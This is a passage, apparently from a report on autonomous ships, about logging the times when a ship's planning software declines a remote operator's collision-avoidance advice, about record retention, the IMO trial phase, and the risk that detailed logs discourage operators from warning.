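The times in the log matter most. Suppose the kayak turns back at 0 seconds and the operator opens the ship's screen at 25 seconds. The operator marks the kayak at 40 seconds, and the planner declines the advice a second later, but the refusal does not appear on the screen until 60 seconds. After 82 seconds, no turn can keep the required distance. If the log recorded only when the operator first looked at the screen, the operator would appear to have had 57 seconds to act. The full log shows that the software took 19 seconds to report the refusal, and that the operator then had only 22 seconds left.

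Thirty days is a short time to keep such records, since a legal claim may arrive much later. Records of declined advice are worth keeping even when nothing went wrong, because a pattern may appear only after months. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO’s Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, wants the trial phase to collect this kind of evidence, including near misses, failed transfers of control, interactions with vessel traffic services, and cases in which it was unclear who had control. Otherwise, carefully controlled promotional trials could create false confidence.

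Detailed logs could also discourage operators from giving advice. An operator who expects a manager to examine every unnecessary warning may wait until the danger is certain, when the ship has less time to respond. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing not to discipline operators for cautious warnings that turn out to be wrong.
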